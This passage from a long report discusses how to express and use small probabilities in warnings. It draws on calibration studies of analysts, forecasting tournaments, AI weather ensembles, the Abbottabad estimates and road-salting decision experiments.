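| 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% |

The correction cut the typical gap between stated and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But it also changed every 10% probability to zero, so a warning service that adopted it would improve its score by deleting the unlikely scenarios from its warnings.

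The Canadian record can't show whether the analysts could have told a 1% chance from a 3% chance, because their scale had no step between 0 and 10%. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts also had no clear outcome, and Mandel and Barnes left them out of the main results. The two outside experts agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded. That is good enough for checking a 75% forecast, but for events with a 1% chance, a few miscoded outcomes could outnumber the real occurrences.

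A follow-up, Mandel and Barnes's *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), examined 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which could be scored. The analysts had expressed the probabilities in these forecasts with words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers. The analysts were again very well calibrated but underconfident.

### How much precision is worth keeping

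Forecasting tournaments offer a better test of fine distinctions, because the organizers write questions with clear answers and the participants can state any percentage. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies. The 380 questions covered matters such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of the band that a verbal scale would have put it in, and measured how much the Brier score got worse:

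| Scale used for rounding | Average added error, all forecasters | Average added error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three levels of confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, as with "we judge" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants in each year. Their errors rose by such large percentages partly because the errors were small to begin with, and partly because a few questions raise the averages. On the median question, ODNI's scale added 1.7% to their error.

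The most informative comparison for warnings is between the two seven-band scales. ODNI's has narrow bands at the ends, while the other scale's bands are equal, so its lowest covers everything from 0 to 14%. The narrow bands preserved much more of what superforecasters knew, which supports Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice to state small probabilities more exactly than other probabilities.

Most people in the tournament would have gained little from following that advice. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts between 0 and 14%, superforecasters' error rose by 86% on average and by 32% on the median question. Across all forecasters, error rose by 3.4% on average but fell slightly on the median question. Typical forecasters' distinctions among small probabilities therefore added little accuracy, and some of their forecasts were too close to zero.

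This skill seems teachable. The organizers randomly assigned some participants to an hour of probability training and some to teams, and the forecasts of both groups supported finer distinctions between probabilities. Education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers accounted for accuracy. So the former analyst who wanted to cut ODNI's seven bands to four was too pessimistic about what good forecasters can do. However, the average forecast looked only 76 days ahead, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could separate 1% from 3%.

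Prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, provide a larger record. *The knowability of the future* covers about a million contracts on four platforms and finds that, overall, events happen about as often as the market prices imply. But the forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections, according to *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*, a Hebrew report on the research (Blizovsky, 2026). Someone who relied on a market's price for the risk of war without adjusting it would, on average, prepare too often.

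AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The comparison averages the scores on all questions and doesn't score rare events separately, so it can't show whether 1% forecasts from people or bots are reliable. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks researchers still need to learn how far the bots' success extends beyond traditional questions.

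### Weather ensembles

Weather forecasters can check small probabilities more easily, because they forecast for thousands of places every day. But an ensemble of limited size can miss a rare event. The physical ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has 51 runs. If a storm has a 1% chance and each run independently has a 1% chance of producing it, there is a 60% chance that no run will contain it. A forecaster who reported the share of runs with the storm would then report a probability of zero.

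AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics at every step, so each run takes far less computing and ensembles can be larger. A group led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has made an AI ensemble with 7,424 runs, in which a storm with a 1% chance of occurring should appear about 74 times.

AI ensembles have also done well on accuracy. In tests on 2019 weather, published in Nature in December 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the European Centre's physical ensemble on 97% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. It also predicted extreme heat, cold and wind better. The Centre put its own AI ensemble into service alongside the physical one in July 2025 and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. NOAA followed in December 2025, and also runs a combined ensemble of AI and physical forecasts that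 it says outperforms either kind alone on most measures.

The doubts concern events more extreme than those in the models' training data. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from an AI model's training data. The model then failed to forecast category 5 storms and predicted weaker ones instead. It did better when its training data included storms of similar strength in another ocean. If a model can't produce a category 5 storm, it will put the probability of one at zero whether it is run 50 times or 7,000. A service that wants to warn of unprecedented weather therefore has good reason to keep running its physical models.

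### How many forecasts a rare event needs

Suppose that a forecaster gives 1% to many events whose true probability is 3%. The number of forecasts needed to expose her error depends on how often the checkers will accept being wrong. Let them accept a 5% chance of accusing a forecaster whose 1% is correct, and require an 80% chance of catching one whose events really happen 3% of the time. The usual approximation is

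n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 240

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. In 240 forecasts, the expected number of events is two or three if the true rate is the forecast 1%, and about seven if it is 3%. The normal approximation is rough with so few events, and an exact calculation gives about 260 forecasts. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 800 forecasts, and telling 1 in 1,000 from 3 in 1,000 takes about 2,400.

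The forecasts must also be largely independent. If an analyst updates the chance of one invasion every day for 240 days, her forecasts still cover only one crisis. For the same reason, Friedman and colleagues treated their 888,328 forecasts as evidence on only 380 questions. An agency that assessed 20 separate dangers a year, each with a 1% probability, would need 12 years to reach 240 independent forecasts, and by then most of the analysts might have left.

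A record with no failures is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the river town's wall has held on 100 similar occasions, its chance of failure each time could still be as high as 3%, since a wall with that chance would hold 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. So even after 100 successes, the manager could barely conclude that the risk was below her threshold for moving people.

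### Evidence other than a track record

In his appendix to the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a NASA space shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the accident. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of 24 safe flights was still 79%, so the record could not show which estimate was right. When the program ended in 2011, two shuttles had been lost in 135 flights, or about 1.5%.

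Engineers had better evidence of the risk than the number of safe flights. On earlier missions, hot gas had damaged the booster rockets' rubber seals, the part that failed on Challenger. Such near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a danger before one happens. They are easy to misread because they end safely. Feynman criticized NASA for treating flights that survived the damage as proof of a safety margin.

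Analysts can also break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck did this for the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. They estimated the chance that a tile would come off, that its neighbors would follow, that heat would burn through the skin, and that a vital system beneath would fail. They found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, so NASA could see where to concentrate maintenance even if the total risk was uncertain.

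Multiplying the probabilities of each step can badly understate a risk when the steps share a cause. Suppose the river town's wall fails only if there is extreme rain (10%), the pumps stop (30%) and the soil under the wall gives way (20%). Multiplying these gives 0.6%. But extreme rain may flood the pumps and soften the soil. If it raises the chance that the pumps stop to 60% and the chance that the soil gives way to 50%, the result is 3%, close to the point where the manager should move people.

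Forecasts of political events usually start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. If 2 of 40 past mobilizations on a border led to an invasion, that suggests a 5% chance. Suppose the army has also set up field hospitals this time, and did so in six of the past cases, including both that led to an invasion. The figure is then 33%, but it rests on only six cases. No formula determines which group of cases to use. An analyst can still report both figures and explain her choice, which gives the reader more to examine than an unexplained "unlikely".

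### Emissions scenarios

Some experts think that nobody should assign probabilities to certain questions. Climate researchers debated this after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 and declined to say which were more likely. In Nature in 2001, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers can't judge how serious a danger is without some idea of its probability. He argued that if the experts who built the scenarios didn't estimate the probabilities, readers who knew less would make their own estimates.

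Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that natural scientists derive probabilities from repeated measurements, but society's future happens only once. Emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet. They thought probabilities from experts would give a false impression of knowledge and hide the real uncertainty.

The best argument against assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios is that a forecast can change what it forecasts. If governments read that dangerous warming has a 70% chance and respond by closing coal plants, the 70% may no longer apply. An analyst could avoid this by giving a separate probability for each policy, but she would still have to guess at inventions and politics decades ahead. Experts asked in 2000 would have had little basis for predicting how cheap solar power became.

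Later use of the scenarios supports Schneider, because leaving out probabilities did not stop readers from treating an extreme case as the expected one. Many studies and news reports treated RCP8.5, a later scenario with very high emissions, as the path the world would follow without new policies. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in Nature in 2020, arguing that the scenario had become increasingly implausible.

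Climate researchers have only partly followed Schneider. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low but gave no number. The scenarios designed for the next round of climate models range from high to very low emissions and also lack probabilities, though their designers lowered the top of the range because they judged the old one implausible. Other researchers do give numbers. Adrian Raftery and colleagues estimated in 2017 that warming by 2100 had a 5% chance of staying below 2°C and would most likely fall between 2.0 and 4.9°C. Economists who calculate the average damage from a ton of carbon dioxide also have to use probabilities, because they need to weight each possible outcome by its likelihood.

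### Choosing without agreed odds

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out in 2003, starts from the decision instead of the forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test several plans against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which each plan fails, then try to improve it so that it does tolerably well in most futures. The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method in its 2012 study of the Colorado River, which found that Lake Mead was most vulnerable in futures that combined lower average flow with a long drought.

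The river town shows the attraction. Suppose the manager asks her engineers for a fourth option. For $0.4 million in total, they could lay sandbags and move only the most valuable equipment, which would prevent the loss from minor flooding and cut the loss from a wall failure to $40 million:

| Action | Cost if no flood | Cost if minor flood | Cost if wall fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | $2 million | $100 million |
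| Lay sandbags | $0.2 million | $0.2 million | $100.2 million |
| Sandbags and some equipment | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $40.4 million |
| Move people and equipment | $3 million | $3 million | $13 million |

With the chance of minor flooding still at 15%, the new option has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of wall failure is between about 0.3% and 8.7%, so forecasters no longer need to agree on whether that chance is 1% or 5%. Looking for a better precaution may be more useful than spending the same time refining the probability.

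That result still relies on a rough probability. A manager who refused to use any probability could choose the action with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much more she pays than she would have paid with the best action for the scenario that occurs. If she moves everyone, her regret is at most $3 million, when there is no flood. If she chooses the new option, it could reach $27.4 million, when the wall fails. By this rule she should move everyone, even if engineers put the chance of failure at one in a million.

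Advocates of robust decision making who apply such a rule usually also calculate how likely the bad futures would have to be for another plan to be better, and then ask whether anyone believes they are that likely. This is a sensible use of weak evidence, but the last step still depends on a judgment of probability. The choice of futures also matters, because analysts who count the share of computer runs in which a plan fails are in effect treating every run as equally likely.

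Nobody can test a plan against a scenario that the warning leaves out, so the method doesn't support giving only the most likely hypothesis. But it does weaken the case for exact figures, because a warning that put the wall's chance of failure "somewhere between 0.5 and 8%" would give this manager all the information she needed.

### The odds at Abbottabad

In spring 2011, President Barack Obama's advisers gave him widely different probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%. Many others said about 80%, the agency's deputy director of intelligence said 60%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

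In their article on these estimates, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama's advisers should have given him one number. They compare the choice to drawing a marble from one of two urns that look the same, where 40% of the marbles in one and 80% in the other are red. Your chance of drawing red is 60%, the average of the two. If you have reason to think you're twice as likely to have the 80% urn, your chance is 67%. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95% is 69%, so Obama's fifty-fifty gave extra weight to the lowest figures. That was probably a mistake, because the lowest estimate came from a "red team" told to be skeptical.

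Averaging works only if the analysts have seen the same evidence. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and raises her estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40%. The average is 35%, but each analyst would raise their estimate further if they learned what the other knew. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84%.

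Their advice applies to the probability of an outcome. A range of possible outcomes, such as the paths for inflation in the Bank of England's fan charts, should stay a range. The compound at Abbottabad might have housed another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse instead of bin Laden, and a raid on each would have had different consequences. A single probability for bin Laden leaves out those alternatives, so analysts should list it alongside the probabilities of the others.

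The advisers should then have told Obama separately about the number's responsiveness, or how far it might move. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine three reports that all put the chance at 70% today but differ in what analysts may believe in a month:

| Report | Possible estimates in a month |
|---|---|
| Collection is exhausted | 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely |
| Small changes are likely | 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in twenty) |
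| Decisive evidence may arrive | 100% (35% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 0% (15% chance) |

The possible estimates in each row average 70%, as they must. If analysts expected their estimate to rise, they should already have raised it.

Suppose a president would order a raid at any probability above 55%. With the first report, he gains nothing by waiting, because he would order the raid whatever the new estimate was. With either of the others, new evidence might lead him to call off a raid that would have failed. If his 55% threshold reflects how he weighs success against failure, the information in the third report is worth about twice as much to him as the information in the second. He must weigh that value against the risk that bin Laden notices the surveillance and leaves. A statement of "moderate confidence" would not have helped him choose, because analysts can have poor evidence and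 no prospect of getting more.

### Should a range stay a range?

Some philosophers and statisticians, including Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce, defend imprecise probabilities. They hold that when there is little evidence, an honest belief may be a range of probabilities rather than a single number.

Friedman and Zeckhauser regard the preference for known odds as a fallacy. They cite an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever color wins. If these people are acting on probabilities, they must think red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible. Defenders of ranges answer that such people hold no exact probability for either color and are being cautious because they don't know the mixture.

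That caution can mean refusing a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga described a pair of bets in 2010 that can be adapted to Abbottabad. One pays $15 if bin Laden is there and loses $10 if he isn't. The other pays $15 if he isn't there and loses $10 if he is. Someone who believes only that the chance is between 30 and 95%, and who judges each bet by the least favorable probability in that range, will refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a $5 gain. Defenders of ranges reply that a sensible person would consider the bets together, and that the fault lies in the worst-case rule, not the range. That is a fair reply, but they then need another rule for deciding how to act, and they disagree about what it should be.

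Their objection is strongest for the rare events that matter most in warnings. Suppose engineers can say only that the wall's chance of failure is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The midpoint is about 0.5%, but if they treat each tenfold step as equally important, the middle is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. The town could justify spending about $450,000 to prevent a $90 million loss using the first figure, but only $90,000 using the second. The urns don't help here, because nobody has a reason to weight the possible values in any particular way. Friedman and Zeckhauser recognize part of the problem when they note that treating "remote" as the middle of 0 to 10% would make it mean 5%, far more than analysts often intend.

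A decision maker who must act today will behave as if the probability were above or below her threshold, even if she names no figure. Friedman and Zeckhauser are right that analysts usually have better grounds than she does for choosing one. But if they give only the figure and its responsiveness, she can't see how much of it came from evidence rather than a choice of weights. With a range, she can see when that choice matters. If the manager's only options are sandbags and a full move, a range of 0.01 to 1% is entirely below her threshold, and she can lay sandbags without asking how the engineers would average the figures. If the range is 1 to 5%, she should ask them for their best single estimate and how they reached it.

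## Experiments: deciding with and without probabilities

A well-calibrated probability helps only if the manager understands and uses it. Psychologists and economists have studied how people use probabilities by paying volunteers to play games in which a precaution costs much less than an unprotected loss. The researchers set the costs and probabilities, so they know the best decision in every round and can measure how far players given different forecasts fall short of it.

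### Salting the roads

Mark Roulston, Gary Bolton and colleagues introduced a game in 2006 in which the player manages a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, used a version with 120 simulated winter days. Each day the player sees a forecast of the overnight low, decides whether to spend $1,000 on salt, and then learns the actual temperature. If she didn't salt and the temperature fell to 32°F or below, she pays a $6,000 penalty. Salting therefore saves money on average when the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%. A player who made the best choices throughout could expect to take home $5 to $10 in cash.

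The 304 players were psychology students at the University of Washington. All saw a single forecast temperature, such as 35°F, and one group saw nothing else. Another group also saw the percentage chance of freezing, and a third saw the same chance as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The remaining students saw advice from a computer program, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

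LeClerc scored decisions by their expected cost, so that luck would not affect the results. Leaving the roads unsalted at a 20% chance of freezing counted as $1,200, whether or not they froze. The table shows how much more than the best policy each group's decisions cost per night. It covers students who began with fairly accurate forecasts and later received forecasts with twice the average error:

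| What students saw | Excess cost per night, average error 3.3°F | Excess cost per night, average error 6.5°F |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and percentage chance | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and "days like this" | $89 | $320 |

With the more accurate forecasts, knowing the probability reduced the excess cost by about a third. When the errors doubled, every group did worse. The chance of freezing was now at least 26% every night, so the best policy was to salt every time. Students without probabilities salted on 58% of comparable nights, down from 63%, while students with probabilities salted on 72%, up from 64%. The probabilities showed that ice had become more likely, whereas students without them could see only that the forecasts were often wrong.

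These results come from only about half of the students. The others began with the inaccurate forecasts, and among them LeClerc found no significant difference between the groups, even after the forecasts improved. These students also trusted the accurate forecasts less than students who had started with accurate ones. A service that starts publishing probabilities after a run of bad forecasts may therefore gain less than the table suggests.

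Students who saw only a temperature allowed for the forecast being wrong. When they named a cut-off for salting, the most common one was 34°F, two degrees above freezing. With a probability, they could have judged how much the possible error mattered on a particular night.

### Advice and false alarms

The advice matched the best policy, but students who received it did not do significantly better than those who saw only a temperature. On average, they followed it for three days before departing from it. LeClerc suspected that false alarms had discouraged them. Over the 60 more accurate forecasts, the program recommended salting 42 times, but the roads would have frozen on only 17 of those nights.

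In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc showed one group the arithmetic behind the advice and told another that following it would pay in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved the expected cost of the students' decisions or their trust in the forecasts, but students with advice made fewer mistakes on nights when the chance was near 17%.

A third experiment, with 178 students, combined the advice with a probability. This lowered the expected cost per night from $1,121 with a plain temperature to $1,034 when the probability was a percentage, or $1,054 when it was phrased in terms of "days like this". LeClerc concluded that combining the two worked best, but no group in that experiment saw the probability without the advice. An earlier summary of this research, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn,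 2011), reported that adding advice to a probability brought no further improvement.

Psychologists call the loss of trust after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Roulston and Smith's model suggested that a service could reduce it by warning only when it was surer of the event. LeClerc tested this idea on 388 students over 60 nights, with a penalty of $5,000, so that salting paid above a 20% chance. The program recommended salting at a different probability for each group. Some students also saw the chance of freezing. There were 18 freezing nights:

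| Chance at which the program recommended salt | Nights with a recommendation | False alarms | Freezes without a recommendation | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

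Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% gave students 11 fewer false alarms but missed four more freezes. It did not significantly change their decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. Adding a probability to the advice at the 20% threshold saved about $59 a night and made students more likely to follow it. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) report the same pattern and also find that very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions.

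However, the range of false alarm rates was narrow. Even the program that waited for a 40% chance was wrong on 53% of the nights when it recommended salt (8 of 15), and the one that acted at 10% was wrong on 68%. The experiment does not show how long people would keep responding to a service that warned of every danger with a 3% chance, with or without the probabilities.

### Recommendations, probabilities and defaults

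Bolton and Elena Katok later studied the question with a game that didn't involve weather. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), students played 100 rounds and could lose 100 tokens in each round. They knew that the chance of a loss changed from round to round but averaged 50%. They could avoid the risk by paying 25 tokens in one version of the game and 75 in the other. Four groups of 30 students played each version.

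A player without a forecast has a sensible default in each version. If protection costs 25 tokens, she should always buy it, because the average expected loss is 50. If it costs 75, she should never buy it. A forecast helps her by identifying the rounds in which she should depart from that default. The table shows how often players made the better choice:

| What players saw | Cost 25: pay (default) | Cost 25: don't pay | Cost 75: don't pay (default) | Cost 75: pay |
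|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 70% | 28% | 77% | 22% |
| Probability | 78% | 94% | 81% | 88% |
| Recommendation | 87% | 68% | 86% | 62% |
| Both | 83% | 91% | 83% | 82% |

Recommendations were more effective than probabilities at keeping players on their default, but less effective at getting them to switch. Players who saw both got most of the benefit of each.

The last column most resembles a warning of a rare disaster, because people normally take no precaution and have to be persuaded to pay for one. In those rounds, players made the right decision 88% of the time when given a probability and 62% when given a recommendation. But a precaution that costs 75 tokens is worthwhile only if the chance of losing 100 is above 75%, so these players needed to act only when the loss was likely, whereas a rare disaster is unlikely. When protection cost less, it was worth buying at any chance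 above 25%, but buying it was already the default.

False alarms help explain the pattern. Players were less willing to leave their default the more often earlier forecasts had pointed to an action that turned out to be wrong, but they were no less willing to stay with it. This makes sense, since someone who stops trusting the forecasts will do what she would have done without them. The effect appeared in both groups, but it was more than 50% larger among players who saw only recommendations than among those who saw probabilities.

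In a second study, with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some players how they had derived the recommendations. The explanation slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not significantly change how often players made the better choice. Like the students with the road-salting advice, these players seem to have needed the probability for each round, not a general assurance that the recommendations took it into account.

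Conditions in the game also favored recommendations more than real life would. Every player in a group faced the same cost and the same possible loss, so one recommendation suited them all. Bolton and Katok acknowledge that the right recommendation for one user may be wrong for another, as it would be for Richardson's raisin growers and road authorities.

### When a small chance is worth acting on

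The evidence is less favorable to probabilities when a hazard is unlikely but precautions are still worthwhile. LeClerc notes that in a 2009 road-salting experiment by Limor Nadav-Greenberg and Susan Joslyn, seeing the probability of freezing did not help players in this situation. In his own experiment with 304 students, when the chance of freezing was between 17 and 23%, students who saw a percentage wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only a temperature.

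When the chance was between 10 and 16%, the same students salted unnecessarily only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for those who saw only a temperature. The percentages therefore helped them tell the nights apart, but also led them to wait for a higher chance before salting. Those who described a percentage cut-off put it at 31% on average, almost twice the correct figure. Of the 155 students who saw some form of probability, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

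Adding advice did not solve this problem. In one experiment, students given both advice and a percentage left the roads unsalted 60% of the time when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, compared with 55% for those given a plain temperature.

Psychologists have offered two explanations for such gambling. One is that people take more risks to avoid a certain loss than to improve on a certain gain. Salting the roads is a certain loss of $1,000, and leaving them unsalted is a gamble to avoid it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a disease was expected to kill 600 people, and participants faced the same choice described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. When it was about saving lives, 72% preferred to save 200 people for certain over a one in three chance of saving everyone. When it was about deaths, 78% preferred a one in three chance that nobody would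 die over letting 400 people die for certain.

The other explanation is that people who learn about an unlikely event from experience over many rounds tend to treat it as less likely than it is. A player who skips the salt at a 20% chance gets away with it four times in five, and each time, her choice seems right. But this can't explain the whole difference between the groups, because students who saw only a temperature had similar experiences.

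Waiting too long costs little in the road-salting game. At a 20% chance of freezing, leaving the roads bare costs only $200 more on average than salting them. In the river town, where moving people is worthwhile once the chance that the wall fails exceeds about 3%, a manager who waited for a 30% chance would lose far more. At 20%, laying sandbags instead of moving people would cost $15.2 million more on average.

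People seem to adjust their cut-off to the costs. When shown the probabilities, Bolton and Katok's players mostly chose correctly in both versions of the game, even though the correct cut-off was 25% in one and 75% in the other. It is unclear whether they could adjust as well to a cut-off of 3%. With a cut-off between 25% and 75%, a player can rely on a rough sense of what is likely, but at 3% she has to act against that sense.

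### A night of extreme cold

One of LeClerc's experiments comes close to testing a warning with several scenarios. In it, 294 students managed roads that might stay above freezing, have an ordinary freeze, or reach extreme cold of 0°F or below. Ordinary salt cost $1,000 and prevented a $6,000 penalty for an ordinary freeze. A special treatment cost $2,000 and prevented both that penalty and a $12,000 penalty for extreme cold. On one night out of 60, the forecast low was just above 0°F, and the chance of extreme cold was 10, 17, 24 or 31%, depending on the group.

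Some students saw only the forecast temperature. Others also saw the percentage chances of a freeze and of extreme cold. A third group saw an odds ratio, which compares tonight's odds with those of a typical winter night. A 24% chance means odds of 24 to 76, or about 0.32. The odds of extreme cold on a typical night were about 1 to 30, or 0.033, so the forecast described the odds as 9.5 times greater than usual. The table shows how many students in each group chose the special treatment:

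| Chance of extreme cold | Forecast temperature | Temperature only | Temperature and percentages | Temperature and odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6°F | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 5°F | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 3°F | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 2°F | 83% | 29% | 91% |

Students who saw percentages made the best decisions on the other nights, but on this one they were the least likely to protect the town. Overall, 19% of them chose the special treatment, compared with 55% of those who saw only a temperature and 70% of those who saw odds ratios. A forecast of 3°F alarmed most students, but adding the 24% chance of 0°F or below apparently reassured them.

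Their mistake was even larger than LeClerc calculated. His threshold of one in six for the special treatment is right if the alternative is no salt at all. But with a forecast low of 6°F, a freeze of some kind was practically certain, so the real alternative was ordinary salt. The special treatment cost only $1,000 more than ordinary salt and prevented a $12,000 penalty, so it was worth choosing if the chance of needing it was above one in twelve, or about 8%. At a 10% chance, ordinary salt had an expected cost of 1,000 + 0.1 × 12,000, or $2,200, against $2,000 for the special treatment, so the students whom LeClerc counted as too cautious for choosing the special treatment at 10% were right.

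This is some evidence against giving a probability for every scenario in a warning, because students with the fuller forecast prepared less for the worst one. But the result comes from a single night, with about 24 students in each cell of the table. The comparison also differs from the choice that most warning services face. People given only the forecaster's best estimate of the temperature can still anticipate the extreme outcome, because 3°F is obviously close to 0°F. People told only that "no flood" is most likely, or that Japan will probably land in the Philippines, have no indication that a wall might break or that Japan might attack Hawaii.

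The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that when people can already see that a danger is close, giving its chance as a small percentage can make them less careful. A forecaster could reduce this effect by adding a comparison, for example that a 24% chance of extreme cold is more than seven times the usual chance. She should keep the percentage, because a ratio alone can make a trivial risk look urgent, as when a chance rises tenfold from one in a million to one in 100,000. LeClerc did not test a percentage and a ratio together, so the benefit of combining them is still a guess.

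### Officials reading and writing numbers

National security officials might respond differently from students. Some scholars and intelligence professionals fear that numbers make guesses look scientific and so encourage leaders to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern on 3,017 people recruited online and 407 officials in advanced military education programs, most of them US officers of about the rank of colonel.

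In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. In one version, it was "likely" that the hostages were in a certain compound and "very likely" that special forces could free them if they were there. In another version, the chances were 65% and 80%. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

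Online participants' average support for the operations was 0.45 points lower with numbers than with words. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage story, average support fell from 5.3 with words to 4.5 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The other 208 officials read three different stories. Their support fell by 0.9 points for the same version of the hostage story, but by only 0.1 points overall, which could easily be chance. The evidence that numbers made officials more cautious therefore comes mostly from one story.

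Friedman and colleagues don't know whether the caution came from clearer thinking or from a dislike of numbers. One possible reason for the caution is that readers can multiply numbers but not words. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of freeing them if they are, the raid has a 52% chance of success. "Likely" followed by "very likely" sounds better than 52%. Caution in this experiment meant not launching a raid, so the result doesn't show that officials would be more willing to pay for a precaution.

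The second experiment compared percentages with phrases as ways of expressing probability. Participants answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some used percentages and others chose among seven phrases, which the researchers converted into numbers. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse on average than those who used phrases. Other conversion methods reduced the gap to between 6 and 11%.

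Officials who gave percentages did worse than those who used phrases because they were overconfident. Their estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used phrases. Among the more accurate half of the officials, the two groups did not differ significantly in performance, and Friedman and colleagues think that training could correct the problem. Until it does, asking for numbers may lead weaker forecasters to push small probabilities even closer to zero, where overconfidence does the most harm in a warning.

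Friedman's 2025 follow-up suggests that the underlying overconfidence is widespread. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), about 1,900 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made 60,000 assessments. Statements that they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time, so the alternatives, to which they in effect gave a 10% chance, were true about 40% of the time. A decision maker who relied on warnings that badly calibrated would prepare for far too few of the unlikely scenarios.

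Mandel and Barnes found the opposite error in Canadian intelligence analysts, who were too cautious. But the analysts made their forecasts as part of their work on a particular region, while the officials answered survey questions on many subjects.

### From the games to real warnings

*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* provides the most general support for reporting probabilities. It is a "living" review, which Ripberger and colleagues intend to keep updating, of research on how people respond to risk messages that contain probabilities. They conclude that ordinary people can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that well-presented probabilities generally improve decisions, though the night of extreme cold shows how much can depend on the presentation.

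Most of the players in these games were American university students, but other people can learn from probabilities too. In a 2001 experiment by Anthony Patt, which LeClerc describes, farmers in Zimbabwe with little or no formal training in mathematics chose between maize and millet. They then spun a wheel that showed the chances of a wet or a dry year, and won a little cash if their crop suited the result. Their choices improved over several rounds.

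Students in these games saw the result of each decision at once and could try again dozens of times, while a town manager might face one serious flood in her career. She would have less chance to learn what a 5% forecast means, but also fewer false alarms to discourage her. The students could lose a few dollars at most. People whose homes or lives are at risk might study the numbers more carefully, or be too frightened to take them in.

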